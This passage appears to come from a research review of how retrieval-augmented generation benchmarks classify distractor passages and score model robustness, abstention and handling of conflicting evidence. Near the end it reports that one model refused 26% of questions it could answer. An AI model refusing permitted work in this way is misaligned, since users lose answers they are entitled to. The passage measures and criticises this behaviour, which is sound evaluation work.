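| | Counterfactual | Mostly conflicting |
| Wu and colleagues (NoiserBench) | Semantic noise | Off-topic |
| | Supportive noise | Related without the answer, possibly some misleading |
| | Counterfactual noise | Misleading or conflicting, depending on the model |
| Ming and colleagues (*FaithEval*) | Unanswerable | Related without the answer, possibly some misleading |
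| | Inconsistent | Conflict between passages |
| | Counterfactual | Mostly conflicting |
| Itai and colleagues (*LIT-RAGBench*) | Irrelevant | Related without the answer |
| | Contradictory evidence | Conflict between passages |
| Tang and colleagues | Random noise ("irrelevant") | Off-topic |
| | Counterfactual noise ("misleading") | Misleading or conflicting, depending on the model |
| Xu and colleagues | Context-memory conflict | Conflicting |
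| | Inter-context conflict | Conflict between passages |
| | Intra-memory conflict | None (the model's own answers disagree) |

NoiserBench's label for related passages, "supportive noise", is especially confusing because these passages don't support any correct answer. Its other labels cover spelling mistakes, strings of random words, stray links or code, and questions with a false premise, none of which fall under the four kinds.

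"Unanswerable" contexts are hard to assign to a single kind of distractor. In one *FaithEval* example, the question is whether more people in Dallas commuted by carpool or by public transport in 2009, but the passage gives figures only for 2015. More people carpooled in 2015, so a model that answers "carpooling" goes beyond the evidence but may well be right.

### Conclusions that depend on the kind

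Models look better at abstaining in tests than they are in use if the tests contain only the easier kinds of distractor. Random passages are the easiest. In Yeh and Li's experiments, the tuned Gemma model abstained on 98% of the trivia questions it couldn't answer when the prompt contained a random passage. Related passages can also be too easy. In Setiawan's experiment, models answered well under 1% of prompts when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a wrong answer. If one in five unanswerable prompts contained such a passage, these models would wrongly answer about 9% of all unanswerable prompts, many times their error rate on a test with only missing answers.

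The abstention score in *LIT-RAGBench* has a similar imbalance. Of its 60 items, 54 lack the answering documents, three contain contradictory documents and three contain incomplete ones. A model that always trusted one side of a contradiction but handled everything else perfectly would score 95%, which equals Claude Sonnet 4's score, the best Japanese result in the study. Claude detected all the contradictions, while many other models relied on a single source, but this difference isn't visible in the score alone. Itai and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance.

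Whether a model should ignore the context also depends on the kind of distractor. It should ignore an off-topic passage, but not a true passage that corrects outdated information in its memory. Xu and colleagues accordingly divide many of the proposed remedies into those that keep a model faithful to the context and those that keep it faithful to its memory. A benchmark containing only misinformation favours the remedies that keep a model faithful to its memory, while one containing only updated facts favours those that keep it faithful to the context.

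RGB and *FaithEval* score the same behaviour in opposite ways. On RGB's English counterfactual questions, ChatGPT was right 89% of the time without documents and 9% with documents that contained planted errors. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to resist false information. In *FaithEval*, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of school science questions correctly without a passage. When given passages supporting a false answer, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, it was marked correct only if it gave that false answer, and it scored 47.5%. Ming and colleagues therefore treat the low score as a failure to follow the passage.

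A model that always adopted the passage's claim would score close to zero on RGB's test and close to 100% on *FaithEval*'s. Both scoring rules make sense, because RGB's prompt warns the model that documents may contain errors and asks it to correct them, while *FaithEval*'s tells it to use only the supplied information. But averaging the two results as "counterfactual robustness" would be meaningless, since the tests reward opposite behavior.

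*FaithEval* also combines its three tasks in a summary chart. To score well, a model has to abstain in one task, report a conflict in another and accept a false claim in the third. A model could therefore lose points on one task and gain them on another with little change in the total. The paper does report each task separately, and the scores differ widely. The GPT-4 models averaged about 89% at detecting inconsistent passages, while GPT-4o scored 47.5% on the counterfactual task.

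Claims of general robustness often rest on tests of only one or two kinds of distractor. Tang and colleagues put retrieved passages into the model's reasoning, instead of only in the prompt, so that the model would check them as it would its own reasoning. This improved results with random and counterfactual passages, and they conclude that it makes models more robust to noisy passages. They didn't separately test related passages that lack the answer, which an ordinary search returns much more often than random ones.

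A model that had become more sceptical of every passage would also improve on both tests. To check for this, the researchers supplied only passages containing the right answer and found no general decline. That is reassuring, but some of these passages would have confirmed the model's stored answer and others would have corrected it, so the average could have hidden a loss on the corrections.

The gain with ordinary search results isn't clear evidence of resistance to noise either. Qwen3-8B's average F1 score rose from 32.5% to 40.3%, but it reached 38.6% when the researchers put only the instructions into the reasoning and left the passages in the prompt. Most of this model's gain may therefore come from repeating the instructions. However, Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen3 model in the study, improved only when the reasoning included the passages.

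### Checks that keep the kinds apart

To tell whether a passage conflicts with what a model has learned, an experimenter must first test the model without the passage. RGB does this for each model as a whole, requiring more than 70% accuracy without documents. One model passed with 77%, so on nearly a quarter of the questions it had no correct answer for a false document to contradict. Xu and colleagues recommend selecting questions to match each model's knowledge.

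Asking a model a question once isn't enough to establish what it believes. Models can give different answers to similar questions, mainly because their training data contain contradictions, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026). Suppose a model answers 1889 to the Eiffel Tower question half the time. Experimenters who asked it once, closed-book, would record 1889 as its belief in half of all experiments. Requiring at least eight matching answers out of ten would reduce that share to about 5%, assuming the replies are independent. Varying the wording is better than repeating the same question exactly, since an answer can be stable for one wording and not for another.

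The next step is an entailment check, in which a program estimates whether a passage supports a given answer. Wu and colleagues kept evidence only if the estimated probability of support was at least 0.8. Ming and colleagues had a language model check both that a passage supported the intended answer and that it supported no other. Both checks are needed, because RGB's "Apple Reality Pro" pages would pass a check only for the absence of the right answer.

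Searching a passage for the answer's words is a weaker test of whether it supports the answer than using an entailment program. The sentence "It is a common mistake that the tower opened in 1891" contains 1891 but denies that the tower opened then. An entailment program can also miss a misleading passage, however. If a passage describes an exhibition in 1900 but doesn't state or imply that the tower opened that year, the program should find no support for 1900. A person also has to judge which answer looks most tempting in such passages.

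Length, position and the number of answering passages should be the same for every kind of distractor. Itai and colleagues adjusted each document to about 512 tokens and shuffled the order. RGB always supplied five documents and replaced answering ones with noisy ones, so the number of answering documents varied. ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.3% with no noise to 76.0% when four of the five documents were noisy, but part of the drop may come from having one answering document instead of five.

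Experimenters should also state whether the prompt contains an answering passage. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a dataset in which every item pairs an answering passage with separate off-topic, related and counterfactual ones. This allows a comparison of the kinds, but it can't measure whether models abstain when the answer is missing. Testing only without the answer can't detect excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention scores in both Japanese and English, but it also refused 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, while GPT-4.1 mini refused only 3%.

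When passages conflict, the prompt and the scoring need to use the same rule about which source the model should follow. Experimenters should also test that rule on passages that don't conflict. When Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the passages disagreed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on passages without conflict fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%.

Papers should report results separately for each kind of distractor, including the number of answers, accuracy, abstentions and confident errors. They can also include an overall average if they state the proportion of each kind in that average.

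### Do real passages fit the kinds?

One objection to separating the kinds is that real passages mix them. A single web page about the Eiffel Tower might include its height, a paragraph on the 1900 exhibition, a wrong opening date in a reader's comment and an advertisement for shoes. Cao and colleagues argue that artificial passages differ from what a search program finds in reliable sources, and they found models much more robust than studies with artificial passages had suggested. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that most datasets of conflicts are also artificial, and that the largest reduces conflicts to simple factual mismatches.

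Natural mixes of distractors are worth testing too, but distinguishing the kinds is still useful. Testing on a natural mix measures how often a system fails on one collection of documents, while testing each kind separately helps explain the failures and predict what happens when the collection changes. When a page mixes kinds, an experimenter can label each statement instead of the whole page, then remove one statement at a time to see which removals change the answer.

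Labels also depend on the model and go out of date. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflict between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues built most of RGB from the latest news in 2023 so that models couldn't answer from memory. A current model has probably learned the name Vision Pro, so a page that gives another name, once only misleading, would now conflict with the model's stored knowledge. Fictional subjects, as in *LIT-RAGBench*, avoid this problem, but they can't be used to test conflicts with real stored knowledge.

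Relabelling 1,000 questions with ten closed-book replies each takes just 10,000 short model calls. Only the conflicting and misleading labels need updating, since the others don't depend on the model.

It is also unclear where to stop dividing, since the argument against pooling implies that even four kinds are too few. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, separate six types of conflict between passages alone, including outdated claims, differences in detail and differences of perspective. *MillStone* (2025), summarising a study with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, reports that models are more sensitive to conflicts over dates or logic than to plain misinformation. Longpre and colleagues also disagreed with Xie and colleagues partly because the two groups wrote their false passages differently.

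A workable rule is to separate two kinds if they call for different responses, or if models respond to them so differently that averaging the results would lead to a wrong decision. The four kinds pass this test, and so do true and false conflicting passages. Many finer distinctions matter only for particular uses. For instance, a system that answers questions about current office-holders needs separate results for outdated claims.

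A continuous score, such as the distraction score of Amiraz and colleagues, doesn't require boundaries between kinds, and it may predict harm better than a label. It adapts to each model and can rank two misleading passages that a label would treat as equal. Testing whether it predicts harm better would mean using both the score and the labels to predict errors on the same replies. But the score can't replace the labels, because a false claim and a true correction can both make a model certain to answer, and the model should resist the claim but accept the correction.
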